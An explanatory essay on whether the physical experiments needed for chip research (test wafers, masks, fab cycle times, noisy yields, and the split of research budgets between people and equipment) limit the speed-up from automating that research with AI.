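# How physical experiments limit the gains from automating chip research

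## How chips are improved, and the argument that experiments set a limit

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries microscopic switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. A modern chip has billions of transistors. Chips have been getting cheaper and more powerful for about sixty years, through research that combines thinking with physical experiments. The thinking, or *cognitive labor*, covers everything a researcher could do remotely at a computer, such as drawing circuits, analysing measurements and deciding what to try next. In the experiments, a factory processes silicon or a toolmaker builds a new machine, and engineers test whether the result works as they hoped.

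AI systems already do some of the cognitive labor in chip research and may eventually do nearly all of it. Better chips would then run more AI systems, which could do more chip research. The speed of this loop depends a good deal on experiments, because cognitive labor cannot replace physically processing silicon.

### From a design to a working chip

Chip designers first specify what the chip should do, using a programming language for circuits. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates this code into a layout, which shows where every transistor and wire will sit. The designers simulate the chip to catch mistakes. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA primer from RTL to silicon* estimates that chip complexity grows roughly 50% a year and designers' productivity about 20%, so each generation takes more engineering effort than the last.

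At *tape-out*, the designers hand over the finished layout for mask-making and fabrication. A *mask* is a patterned plate used to print one layer of the chip with light, and a full set has dozens of masks. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that a lithography machine works like a projector. Light passes through the mask, and optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the silicon. The machine then shifts the silicon slightly and prints the next copy.

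The factory, or *fab*, works on *wafers*, discs of silicon up to 30 centimetres across, each with room for hundreds of chips. imec's *How are microchips made?*, an introduction from a Belgian research centre, describes the process. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and a light-sensitive coating goes on top. In the lithography step, ultraviolet light shines through the mask and changes the coating in the pattern of the circuit. Chemicals then etch away the film where the coating no longer protects it, and doping adds impurities that give chosen areas their electrical properties. The fab repeats these steps hundreds of times, building the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. Finally, it tests the wafer, cuts it into chips and packages them. The lithography step determines how small the transistors can be, according to ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*.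 A chip can have as many as 100 layers, and ASML's *How microchips are made* adds that these must all line up to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

*SemiFA* (2026), a paper on automating the analysis of failed chips, points out that any of these steps can introduce defects. The fraction of chips on a wafer that work is called the *yield*, and more steps tend to lower it. If a process has 500 steps and each one independently ruins one chip in a thousand, about 61% of the chips work. If each step ruins one in a hundred, fewer than 1% do. A manufacturer that wants smaller transistors or a new material therefore has to find settings that make hundreds of steps work almost perfectly, both individually and together.

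Most of a manufacturer's research goes into this search. Engineers decide on a change, process some *test wafers* (wafers used for experiments and never sold), measure them and interpret the result. One full pass is a *learning cycle*. Enough cycles produce a new *process node*, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "10-nanometer", which no longer refers to any measured length. Chip designers go through a cruder version of this cycle. If the first chips have a design error, the designers correct it and pay for new masks and another fabrication run, called a *respin*.

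### Who does the research

Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips but own no fabs. They send their layouts to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips under contract. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced processors. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Separate companies make the machines. ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography systems, and the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials make, among other things, the equipment that deposits and etches films. All of these companies, even those that compete with each other, work on future processes in shared research run by imec.

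Chip designers, process engineers and toolmakers rely on experiments to very different degrees. A designer at Nvidia can work for a year or more without testing any silicon, but a process engineer at TSMC needs a steady supply of test wafers, and a toolmaker cannot learn how a new machine behaves until somebody has built one. How much experiments limit progress therefore depends on where future improvements come from. For decades, they came mainly from shrinking transistors. The cost and energy advantages of shrinking "have nearly stopped", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025), and researchers are looking for other ways to improve computers.

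### Computation per dollar and the returns parameter

Progress in chip research is usually measured by *computation per dollar*, the number of elementary calculations that a dollar spent on chips buys. Smaller transistors, a better circuit layout and a higher yield all raise it, so it puts the work of designers, manufacturers and toolmakers on one scale. It does not measure how many chips are made. A second fab identical to the first doubles the supply of chips without making any chip better. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore treats chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. The subject here is chip technology.

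Economists relate research to results with a *returns parameter*, r. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson 2023), an influential model of how AI might accelerate its own development, defines r as the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research done so far, so 100 people working for two years count the same as 200 working for one. For chips, the output is computation per dollar, which is proportional to R^r, where R is cumulative research input.

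If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes computation per dollar four times as high. If r is 0.5, the same doubling raises it by only 41%. Ideas can get harder to find under either value. Even when r is 2, each doubling of computation per dollar takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before.

The value 1 matters once AI systems do the research, because the output then feeds back into the input. In an example adapted from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a fixed budget runs 1,000 AI researchers, who need one year to double cumulative research. The resulting better chips let the same budget run more researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, since there is twice as much past research to match, so it takes less than a year only if the workforce has more than doubled. The table assumes that nothing else holds up the work and that the workforce changes only at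 the end of each doubling.

| r | AI researchers after the first doubling | Time for the second doubling of research | Time for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 2,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4,000 | 6 months | 3 months |

Progress speeds itself up for as long as r stays above 1, and continues but slows down when r is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold for research on AI software.

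The bottom row also shows where such arithmetic has to break down. One year plus six months plus three months, and so on, never adds up to more than two years, so the model implies infinitely many doublings within that time. The fifth doubling would have to take about three weeks, but a wafer can spend months in the fab. Ord (2026) makes the general point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that runaway growth requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink towards zero. If that time has a fixed minimum, progress can still be extremely fast, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. For chips, the trip includes making and installing the new chips, which is one reason Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, where a company can use an improvement almost at once.

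### The argument

The case for a limit has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Better chips require experiments as well as thinking.
2. AI will expand cognitive labor far faster than anyone can expand *experimental capacity*, meaning the wafers, masks, tools and measurement time available for research.
3. Extra cognitive labor is a poor replacement for missing experiments.
4. Therefore the gains from automating chip research are limited.

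In the forum post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab argues from experience that experiments are necessary. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does all office work at ten times human speed.) A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. The same defect can come from contamination, a machine drifting out of adjustment or uneven material, and sometimes no sensor picks up the relevant signal. Some failures stay hidden until the fab is running a thousand wafers a day, and nobody can simulate a kind of defect that nobody has yet seen. These reasons seem sound, though they come from one person's experience and the engineer wrote the post with heavy help from an AI model. The engineer also estimates that AGI, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of leading-edge manufacturing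 capacity from 14% a year to 17 or 18%. This estimate deserves less weight, because the engineer calls it "ultimately a guess" and it concerns making more chips rather than inventing better ones.

The need for experiments is less obvious in chip design. Anna Goldie, a founder of the start-up Ricursive Intelligence, told Jon Peddie Research that a chip now takes two to three years to design and that the company's AI methods cut this to weeks, though she has a commercial interest in the claim. But a 2026 essay on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional body for computer architects, argues that the field now lacks the means to evaluate ideas rather than the ideas themselves. This suggests that evaluation would still limit progress even if AI supplied abundant designs. Some of that evaluation happens in simulation, which requires computing rather than wafers. The next two sections examine the first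 premise by looking at how long experiments take and their share of research spending. The two sections before the conclusion, on architecture and on AI chip designers, also examine it by looking at progress that may need few experiments.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, at running costs like today's, a single leading AI company's computers could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Physical capacity in the chip industry grows much more slowly. The Samsung engineer estimates that a leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, and that the most advanced lithography machine costs about $300 million and has a wait of 12 to 18 months. But these figures are for adding capacity of every kind, and research uses only part of what a fab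 can process. A manufacturer that expected a large enough payoff could give up some sales and use production wafers for tests without building anything. The sections on new chipmaking tools and on adding experimental capacity test this second premise, the mismatch in growth.

The premise about replacement is the one I-would-rather-think-than-test researchers can most reasonably dispute.

More thought about which experiments to run and how to design them could reduce the number needed. But every idea has to be tested eventually, so extra thinking could also add nothing without more experiments. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* describes both possibilities for AI software, where the experiments are computer runs, and calls the existing evidence weak. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with a number called the *elasticity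 of substitution*. Above 1, plenty of thinking can make up for a shortage of wafers. Below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a further objection that sceptics raise about software, which applies equally to chips. As the easy ideas run out, each new one may take more experiments to find, so a fixed capacity for experiments produces less and less progress. The section on how well thinking can replace experiments covers the evidence from failed production ramps, such as Intel's much-delayed 10-nanometer process, and from attempts to learn more from fewer wafers.

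### Three meanings of "limit"

People who accept all three premises can still mean quite different things by the conclusion.

The mildest version of the argument is that the need for physical experiments would slow progress. Hardly anyone disputes this. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* accounts for it by giving physical capital a weight of 0.3 in hardware research and cognitive labor a weight of 0.7. If capital is held fixed, ten times as much cognitive labor produces about five times as much research (10^0.7), and a thousand times as much produces about 126 times as much. In this model, more cognitive labor always produces more research, but with diminishing returns.

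A stronger claim is that experiments put a ceiling on progress. Suppose a learning cycle takes twelve months, eight of them in the fab and the measurement laboratory and four at a desk. If AI cuts the desk work to nothing, the cycle still takes eight months, so research goes through cycles only 1.5 times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. Those researchers might learn more from each cycle, so a ceiling on the number of cycles is not necessarily a ceiling on progress. But if the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiments is below 1, research output itself levels off as labor grows and experimental capacity stays fixed. The same report gives an example from the whole economy, in which unlimited cognitive labor raises total output only about fourfold when physical capital and technology are held constant. A faster fab or more test wafers would raise the ceiling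 on chip research.

The third reading concerns the feedback loop. *Effective returns* are the returns parameter when only cognitive labor increases, and they are lower than r because experiments do not increase too. If effective returns are below 1, AI-driven chip research cannot keep speeding itself up, although it might still get a large one-time boost when AI researchers first arrive. If they stay above 1, the loop can accelerate, at least until it reaches a ceiling, though not necessarily dramatically. By the table's arithmetic, each doubling of research takes 87% as long as the one before if effective returns are 1.2, and 7% longer if they are 0.9. A few years of data would barely distinguish these two cases. Davidson and colleagues think effective returns for chip technology are well above 1, a judgement that depends heavily on how much of chip research is cognitive labor.

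## What counts as an experiment in chip research, and how long it takes

Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, define an experiment as a deliberate comparison of outcomes under different, repeatable conditions, made to explain the differences. Their definition includes *natural experiments*, in which engineers change nothing and search ordinary production data for patterns. These require little beyond the analysis, so abundant AI labor could run many of them. But production data cannot show what an untried material or machine would do, and two measurements may rise together only because an unmeasured factor affects both. Fab engineers therefore always confirm a fix with a *controlled experiment*, in which they change something on purpose, before putting a machine back into production.

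### Kinds of controlled experiment

Controlled experiments take anywhere from an afternoon on one machine to many months. The dollar figures in the table are rough estimates that assume a 7-nanometer process and a *lot* of about 25 wafers, which travel through the fab together in one box.

| Experiment | What it can reveal | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on a blank wafer | Whether a machine deposits, etches or prints as intended | Hours to days | A blank wafer and machine time |
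| Short sequence of steps | Whether one layer or structure has the right shape and electrical properties | Days to weeks | About $10,000 for five layers |
| Full run | How many finished chips work, and how fast they are | Two to four months | About $150,000 |
| Split lot | Which of two or more variants is better | Days to months, depending on where engineers split and measure | Part or all of a full run |
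| Test-chip tape-out | Whether a new circuit or layout works in silicon | A full run plus a week or two for the first masks | About $10 million for masks |
| Reliability test | Whether chips will survive years of use | Often six weeks | Finished chips, ovens and test boards |
| Qualification of a new tool | Whether a machine meets its specification in this particular fab | Months | An expensive machine standing idle |

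A test on a blank wafer can show that a film is too thick, but not whether the film spoils a transistor. A short sequence of steps is more informative because it builds one real structure, such as a layer of wiring. Engineers call any experiment that covers only part of the process a *short loop*. Most chip designs include small test structures for these experiments, and engineers can measure the structures' electrical properties within days, long before the chip is finished.

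A full run takes the wafers through every step. For a 7-nanometer chip, the processing alone costs about $6,000 a wafer, or $150,000 for a lot of 25. Two estimates in Jones (2020), *Economics in the 3D Era*, imply this figure. A set of masks costs $10.5 million, and a wafer costs 18 times as much when a company spreads the price of the masks over 100 wafers as when it spreads it over 100,000. Customers pay $20,000 to $30,000 for an advanced wafer, according to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, so a fab that could have sold the lot gives up $500,000 or more by experimenting on it.

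Engineers can change the temperature, gas or timing of a process step without making new masks. A new layout does require new masks, which at 7 nanometers cost about 70 times as much as processing the first lot of wafers.

A chip that works when it leaves the fab may still fail a year later, so manufacturers age samples artificially with heat and voltage. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-883 Method 1005* requires at least 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at 125°C. Under the standard formula for heat-driven ageing, with a typical value for temperature sensitivity, that is equivalent to about nine years at 55°C. EESemi's *Industry-Standard Reliability Tests* lists a shorter test, of 48 to 168 hours, that weeds out chips likely to fail early. A hotter oven would shorten ageing tests further, but it can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. Some ageing tests can begin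 before the process makes good chips, because the *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* from JEDEC, an industry standards body, provide for wear-out tests on special structures as well as on a working chip.

Experiments that need a new tool take the longest to start. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up foundry, received its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest layers, in December 2024. According to Converge Digest (2025), the first test exposures followed in April 2025 and the first lot of wafers in June. SemiAnalysis prices an EUV machine at $150 million. If the owner writes off that price evenly over five years, the four months before the first exposure cost $10 million. Rapidus was fitting out an entire fab at the time, so adding one machine to a running fab might go faster.

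### From mask layers to months

The *cycle time* of a fab is the time a lot takes from the first processing step to the last. Each mask layer sends the wafers through a similar round of coating, printing, etching and cleaning, so engineers estimate it as:

cycle time = days per mask layer × number of mask layers

Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and 0.8 days for the best fabs. For TSMC's 5-nanometer process, McLellan (2020), in *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5*, reads about 75 masks off the company's charts and quotes Jones's estimate of about 70. Counting one layer per mask, the process would take 70 to 112 days at the average rate and 56 to 60 days at the best fabs' rate. SemiAnalysis puts the actual time at about three months, which works out to 1.2 or 1.3 days per layer.

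At 28 nanometers, a decade earlier, the same arithmetic gave about 40 days. The number of layers does not always rise, because one EUV mask can replace several ordinary ones. TSMC's 5-nanometer process was the first to need fewer masks than the generation before, but the 3-nanometer process that followed has well over 1,000 steps. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* quotes TSMC's chief executive telling investors that production would start in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in early 2023, because the wafers took so long to finish. For 2-nanometer chips, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports a typical cycle time of 120 days. Ishimaru, a Rapidus executive, says that an advanced wafer now takes nearly six months. Because Rapidus sells itself on speed, it has a reason to make competitors look slow, so 120 days is probably the safer number.

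Wafers spend most of this time waiting for machines, according to EmbeddedRelated. Fab equipment is so expensive that owners keep it busy, and busy machines have queues. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals, the average wait equals the processing time when a machine is in use half the time. The wait rises to four times the processing time at 80% use and nine times at 90%. Real fabs schedule better than that, and a commenter on Semiconductor Engineering's article says they often aim for a total time, including waits, of two to three times the processing time.

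### Priority lots

A *hot lot* goes to the front of the queue at every machine. Bohn and Lapré say this roughly halves fabrication time, so a 90-day run would take about 45 days. Priority cannot shorten the run much further, because it removes only the waiting. If a normal run takes two to three times as long as the processing itself, a lot that never waited would still need 30 to 45 days. Rapidus promises 15 days for hot lots, but it plans to achieve this by processing wafers one at a time, which the section on adding experimental capacity discusses. Foundries charge extra for priority, and in 2024 industry sources told DIGITIMES that some TSMC customers were paying 40% more for "super hot runs".

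A fab can give experiments priority without delaying production much. In *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment*, Rastogi (1999) simulated the lithography machines at D2, an Intel fab that developed new processes and made chips for sale on the same equipment. Moving experiments up or down the queue changed their waiting time a lot but changed the production lots' waiting time only slightly.

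Rushing experiments through a fab as hot lots works when they are a minority of the lots there. According to Bohn and Lapré, a new process starts with only experiments, and their share falls to about 5% once production is under way. Early in development, then, a hot lot mostly overtakes other experiments. An AI workforce could not get every result sooner by marking every lot as urgent.

### Why results are noisy

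Two wafers made with the same recipe do not have the same yield. Machines drift, particles land at random, and a wafer that waits hours between two steps can come out differently from one that waits minutes. This variation can hide a real improvement or make a useless change look good.

Bohn and Lapré describe a split lot in which 14 wafers get a new treatment and 10 get the old one. If yields vary from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the two average yields has a standard error of 10 × √(1/14 + 1/10), or about 4.1 points. A new treatment that truly adds 3 points would then look worse than the old one nearly one time in four. Reducing that to one time in twenty would take about 60 wafers per treatment, or five 24-wafer lots in total.

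The error rate matters more because most ideas for changing a mature process make it worse. Suppose one idea in five raises yield by 3 points and each of the other four lowers it by 3 points. If a fab ran this test on every idea and adopted whatever looked better, 55% of the changes it adopted would lower its yield. If half the ideas were good, 23% would. Better thinking beforehand therefore makes a noisy test more useful by raising the share of good ideas, although it doesn't reduce the noise.

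Real fabs have had noise on this scale. In *The impact of process noise on VLSI process improvement*, Bohn (1995) used detailed yield data from five fabs to simulate the same controlled experiments in each. Noise was high in all but the best. It caused a loss of between 10% and more than 100% of what an experiment could in theory have taught, and some experiments were little better than chance. A loss above 100% presumably means that the experiment would have left the fab worse off by leading it to adopt harmful changes. The data are more than thirty years old. Fabs now control their machines far more tightly, but they also run many more steps, so it is hard to say whether the typical experiment has become more reliable.

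Measuring earlier makes an experiment faster and less noisy. In Bohn and Lapré's example, the process has 30 layers at two days each, and engineers suspect that layer 10 is making the chips slow. They can save 18 days by taking a lot that has finished layer 9 and splitting it there. Waiting for finished chips would then take another 42 days, and variation from all 30 layers would blur the result. If they can measure the effect right after layer 10 instead, they get an answer in days, and the noise shrinks by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, assuming every layer adds an equal and independent amount.

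### Faults that appear only in full runs

The reliability of the early measurement depends on how well the engineers understand the fault. They have to know which property of layer 10 predicts the speed of the chip and be confident that nothing in the next 20 layers will interact with the change. Later steps heat the layers below them, for example, and a slightly uneven surface may do no harm until the machine has to print a sharp pattern several layers higher. Even after a successful short loop, engineers watch the first production lots closely, and they have to revise their model of the fault if results from the finished chips don't match those from the test structures.

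Other faults are rare. In a lot of 24 wafers with 500 chips each, a defect that ruins one chip in 10,000 will turn up about once, and nobody will notice it among the ordinary failures.

Bohn and Lapré describe how Bekaert, a steel-wire manufacturer, sometimes applied results from its central research laboratory in its factories. On average, this slowed the factories' learning, because the laboratory's small-scale equipment was too unlike the equipment in the factories. Bekaert ended up doing most of its experiments on a special line inside a factory. Chip companies have much better physical models than wire makers do, but they too run development on production-type equipment. D2 made chips for sale partly to run its experiments under realistic conditions.

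### The serial time limit

Let w be the fraction of a project's calendar time in which nobody can do anything useful except wait for wafers, masks or test results. A project of length T then consists of wT of waiting and (1 − w)T of thinking. If AI does the thinking s times as fast, the project takes wT + (1 − w)T/s, and

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

As s grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/w. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that can run only partly in parallel.

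| Fraction of time spent waiting (w) | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If w is 0.4, infinitely fast thinking makes the project 2.5 times as fast, and thinking ten times as fast makes it about 2.2 times as fast.

Rastogi's thesis allows a rough estimate of w for one full-run experiment. At D2, a wafer took about eight weeks to go through the fab, and setting up the experiment took between two days and a week. If that were the whole cycle, w would be between 0.89 and 0.97, and instant set-up would speed up the work by at most 13%. Allowing two more weeks for planning the experiment and interpreting the result lowers w to 0.73 and raises the maximum speed-up to a factor of 1.4. Much of the set-up time at D2 was spent waiting for signatures on paperwork,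 so a better organised fab could have saved some of it without AI.

For a whole research programme, w is lower, because many questions need only a short loop and engineers may spend weeks thinking about a result that took days to get. The value of w also depends on what counts as waiting. The Chip History Center's *Faster learning cycles* describes companies that centralised or outsourced their analysis laboratories to save money. Their researchers then waited one to two weeks for answers they used to get within a day. AI could remove that delay if it was mostly a queue for an analyst, but not if it was mostly a queue for an electron microscope.

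The limit also assumes that the faster project still needs the same experiments in the same order. The section on learning more from fewer wafers examines that assumption.

### Which waits can run in parallel

Waiting counts towards w only if it falls on the longest chain of tasks in which each depends on the one before. If one team is waiting for wafers while another analyses its own data, work continues in the fab as a whole.

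Bohn and Lapré estimate that one fab could have 50 experiments in progress at once. With a 90-day cycle, that comes to about 200 results a year. But if each full run depends on the result of the one before, only four can be completed in a year. Futurum Group says that advanced chips now take about a year to go from tape-out to a commercial yield, so engineers have time for only three or four sequential runs before the chip is supposed to be profitable.

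Experiments on unrelated questions can run at the same time, and so can experiments on variants of the same idea. Several reliability tests can use chips from one lot. The mask shop can make the masks for the top layers while the fab is still printing the bottom ones. AI researchers could prepare a follow-up experiment for every plausible result, so that the next lot starts on the day the data arrive.

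A wafer has to go through its layers in order. Researchers also need a working chip before they can start a life test on it, and a machine before they can develop a process on it. Suppose a change needs a one-week short loop, a 90-day full run and a six-week life test. Not counting thinking time, that takes about four and a half months, plus another four and a half for a corrected version if the life test exposes a fault.

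Researchers can shorten a chain of this kind by testing later choices before the earlier ones are settled. Instead of answering three yes-or-no questions in three successive runs, they can test all eight combinations in one. A lot of 24 wafers has room for three wafers of each combination, and every question still gets a comparison of 12 wafers against 12. This saves two full runs, or about six months. With ten questions, there are 1,024 combinations. Statistical designs can test only a well-chosen fraction of them, but these designs rely on most of the changes not interacting with one another, and interactions are a large part of why engineers need full runs. Beyond a handful of questions, saving time this way takes many more wafers, and the fab must have room for them. D2 capped the number of experimental wafers in the fab at any one time. Engineers got around the cap by putting some of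 their lots on long-term hold, so that those lots weren't counted.

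## How much of chip research spending goes to people, and how much to wafers, masks and tools

Waiting for wafers can take most of a project's time but little of its budget. Economic models of AI-driven research nevertheless start from budgets, using the *cognitive share*, the fraction of research spending that pays for cognitive labor. A company that spends sensibly divides its money so that an extra dollar produces about as much research whichever input it buys. If 60% of its research money pays for cognitive labor, 1% more cognitive labor should therefore produce about 0.6% more research.

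The closest figure to spending on thinking in company accounts is the pay of research staff, so an estimate has to start there and then correct for the differences between the two.

### Research spending by type of cost

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, asks companies every year how they spend their research money. The percentages below come from its 2022 figures in *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Software publishers serve as a comparison because they spend about as much on research as the chip industry but process no silicon. Depreciation is the value that buildings and machines lose each year.

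| Type of cost | Chips and other electronic components | Chipmaking machinery | Software publishing | All industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits | 52% | 50% | 59% | 53% |
| Stock-based pay | 10% | 6% | 17% | 10% |
| Temporary staff | 2% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| *All pay* | *64%* | *57%* | *80%* | *68%* |
| Materials and supplies | 10% | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| Depreciation | 6% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
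| Leases and small equipment | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| *All physical costs* | *16%* | *21%* | *5%* | *13%* |
| Royalties, purchased services and "other" | 20% | 22% | 14% | 19% |
| Total research spending | $49 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $692 billion |

(Rounding makes some columns add up slightly wrong.)

Chip companies spent almost four times as much on research staff as on identifiable physical costs. Some of those physical costs are for offices, computers and other things that researchers need outside experiments. Software publishers spend 5% of their research budgets on such things. If chip companies spend about the same share, only around 11% of chip research spending goes on recognisable experimental inputs such as wafers, chemicals and fab equipment.

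The last cost category makes the split much less certain, because it holds a fifth of chip research spending, nearly all of it under "other", which NCSES does not break down. If the whole category paid for cognitive labor, the cognitive share would be 84% instead of 64%, but some of it almost certainly pays for experiments. Chip companies reported only $208 million of purchased services, enough for about 20 sets of masks at the 7-nanometer price of $10.5 million. The American industry surely spends more than that on outside mask-making and test runs, so the rest must be reported under materials or "other".

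The chip column also includes makers of connectors and circuit boards. It leaves out research done abroad, and NCSES tells foreign-owned companies to report only what their American subsidiaries do, so most of the research at TSMC, Samsung and ASML is missing. About 29% of the companies in the 2023 survey gave no usable answer. Some of those that did answer stopped reporting costs that year that had never met the official definition of research, so the 2022 totals are somewhat too high. The published figures don't show whether the excess was mostly pay.

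Chip research spending has grown since then, from $52.7 billion in 2022 to $58.3 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, a series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. But the mix of costs probably changes more slowly than the total. According to NCSES, pay made up 61% of research spending across American manufacturing in 2018, and physical costs made up 16 or 17%. By 2022, manufacturers were spending a third more on research, but the two shares had barely changed.

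### Designers, manufacturers and toolmakers

NCSES assigns each company to the industry in which it does most of its research in the United States. It can therefore put a designer such as Nvidia in the same industry as a company with its own fabs, such as Intel, although their research has little in common.

For a rough estimate of a chip design budget, suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and stock. A team of 500 working for two years then costs $300 million. If the design needs one respin, the company pays twice for masks and for processing a first lot of wafers, about $21 million in total at 7 nanometers. People account for 93% of the combined cost. This leaves out design software and computers, which can be expensive but aren't experiments on silicon.

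For a process engineer, the result depends on how many test wafers the fab processes for each engineer. At $6,000 a wafer, the share that goes to people is

300,000 / (300,000 + 6,000 × wafers per engineer per year)

If each engineer uses 10 wafers a year, people account for 83% of the cost. Their share falls to half at 50 wafers and a third at 100. The physical costs in the chip column are about $77,000 for every $300,000 of pay, which is the cost of processing 13 wafers. This figure averages designers, who use hardly any wafers, with process engineers, who may use a great many, so it describes neither group well.

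Toolmakers spend a smaller share of their research budgets on people than chip companies do, and a larger share on materials, because they have to build prototypes of the machines they are researching. One prototype can cost as much as a large team. An EUV machine sells for $150 million, enough to employ 500 engineers for a year at the same assumed pay. The American figures probably understate the share spent on materials at the frontier, because the only company that makes EUV machines is Dutch.

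The split between people and physical costs also depends on who pays for the research. In 2023, American chip companies did $3.4 billion of research that customers, governments and other outsiders paid for. According to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*, 81% of this money went to people and only 7% to physical costs. Outsiders may mostly buy design work, or they may supply some of the wafers and equipment themselves, in which case the experiments took place but their physical costs appear in someone else's accounts.

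### Costs in the wrong column

Technicians are the most obvious difficulty, because their wages count as pay but partly fund physical work, such as loading wafers, cleaning machines and replacing worn parts. If a tenth of the chip industry's research pay goes to physical work, the cognitive share falls from 64% to 57%, or to 48% if a quarter does.

How much to subtract depends on the definition of cognitive labor. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes anything "done by the human brain", even in a physical job. For a plumber, that covers looking at the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second. A technician who notices that a pump sounds wrong is doing cognitive labor on this definition, but an AI system could take over that work only with a microphone on the pump and a person or robot to replace the pump. A narrower definition counts only work that a person could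 do remotely at a computer. On that definition, most of the technician's wage counts as spending on experiments.

When experiments run on a production line, like those at Intel's D2, the company may book the wafers as a manufacturing cost. The lost sale of a lot, worth $500,000 or more at today's prices for advanced wafers, is not recorded as a cost anywhere. Recorded physical costs are then too low, and the cognitive share looks too high. However, the sale price is the right measure only if the fab is full. When demand is weak and machines stand idle, an extra test lot costs little more than its materials. Some of the engineers who improve yields on a production line are also on the manufacturing payroll, which makes the cognitive share look too low.

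Pilot lines distort the figures because companies *capitalize* them, recording an asset and spreading its cost over later years as depreciation. NCSES follows the same rule, so a research budget can include little equipment cost in the year a company buys most of its equipment. In 2022, chip companies spent about $5.0 billion on buildings and equipment for research but recorded only about $2.7 billion of depreciation, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*. Statisticians estimated more than half of the $5.0 billion because of missing answers. Counting the $5.0 billion instead of the depreciation lowers the cognitive share from 64% to 61%. Fully depreciated machines cause a smaller error, since a ten-year-old etcher can still process test wafers but adds no depreciation.

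Part of the price of a new machine pays for the toolmaker's research, much of which is cognitive labor, but the buyer's accounts record the whole price as equipment. Counting that part as cognitive labor would raise the cognitive share of chip research spending only slightly. If a toolmaker spends 15% of its revenue on research, and 57% of that goes to people, about 9% of the price of each machine pays for researchers. Depreciation is only 6% of chip research spending, so the share would rise by about half a percentage point. Even if a third of the price of every machine paid for cognitive labor, including the work of the toolmaker's suppliers, the share would rise by only about two points.

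Stock-based pay is a labor cost, but its recorded value depends on share prices as well as on how much work people do. Across all industries, it grew from 6.5% of research spending in 2018 to 10.4% in 2022. Without it, people would account for 60% of the chip industry's research spending.

The table below applies the larger corrections one after another. The figures in the first two rows come from NCSES. The other rows are based on the assumptions that a tenth of pay is for physical work, that 100,000 test wafers worth $25,000 each are missing from research budgets, and that half of the unclassified spending is for cognitive labor.

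| Successive corrections | Cognitive labor | All research | Cognitive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay as companies recorded it | $31.4 billion | $49.3 billion | 64% |
| Count new equipment instead of depreciation | $31.4 billion | $51.6 billion | 61% |
| Treat a tenth of pay as physical work | $28.2 billion | $51.6 billion | 55% |
| Add test wafers from production lines | $28.2 billion | $54.1 billion | 52% |
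| Add half of the unclassified spending | $33.2 billion | $54.1 billion | 61% |

The share in the last row is close to the share in the first only because counting half of the unclassified spending as cognitive happens to offset most of the other corrections. The share is 52% if none of that spending is counted as cognitive and 71% if all of it is. For the American industry as a whole, about 60% seems a fair estimate, give or take 10 points.

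### The figures in AI forecasts

In their rough note on the three feedback loops, Davidson and colleagues also put human cognitive labor at 60% of all inputs to hardware research, but they assume this figure and give no source. They scale down their returns parameter accordingly, so the assumption directly affects their result. The survey gives the figure some support. It falls between the unadjusted pay shares of 64% for chip companies and 57% for toolmakers, and the corrections above don't clearly point to a higher or lower figure.

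The *Takeoff speeds report* gives physical capital a weight of 30%, based on data on research in general. In the survey, the share is similar, at 32% for all American industries, if everything except pay counts as capital. By the same method, it is 36% for chips and 43% for chipmaking machinery. If only identifiably physical costs count, those two shares fall to 16% and 21%. So 30% could be right for chip research, but data averaged over software, cars and medicines can't show whether it is.

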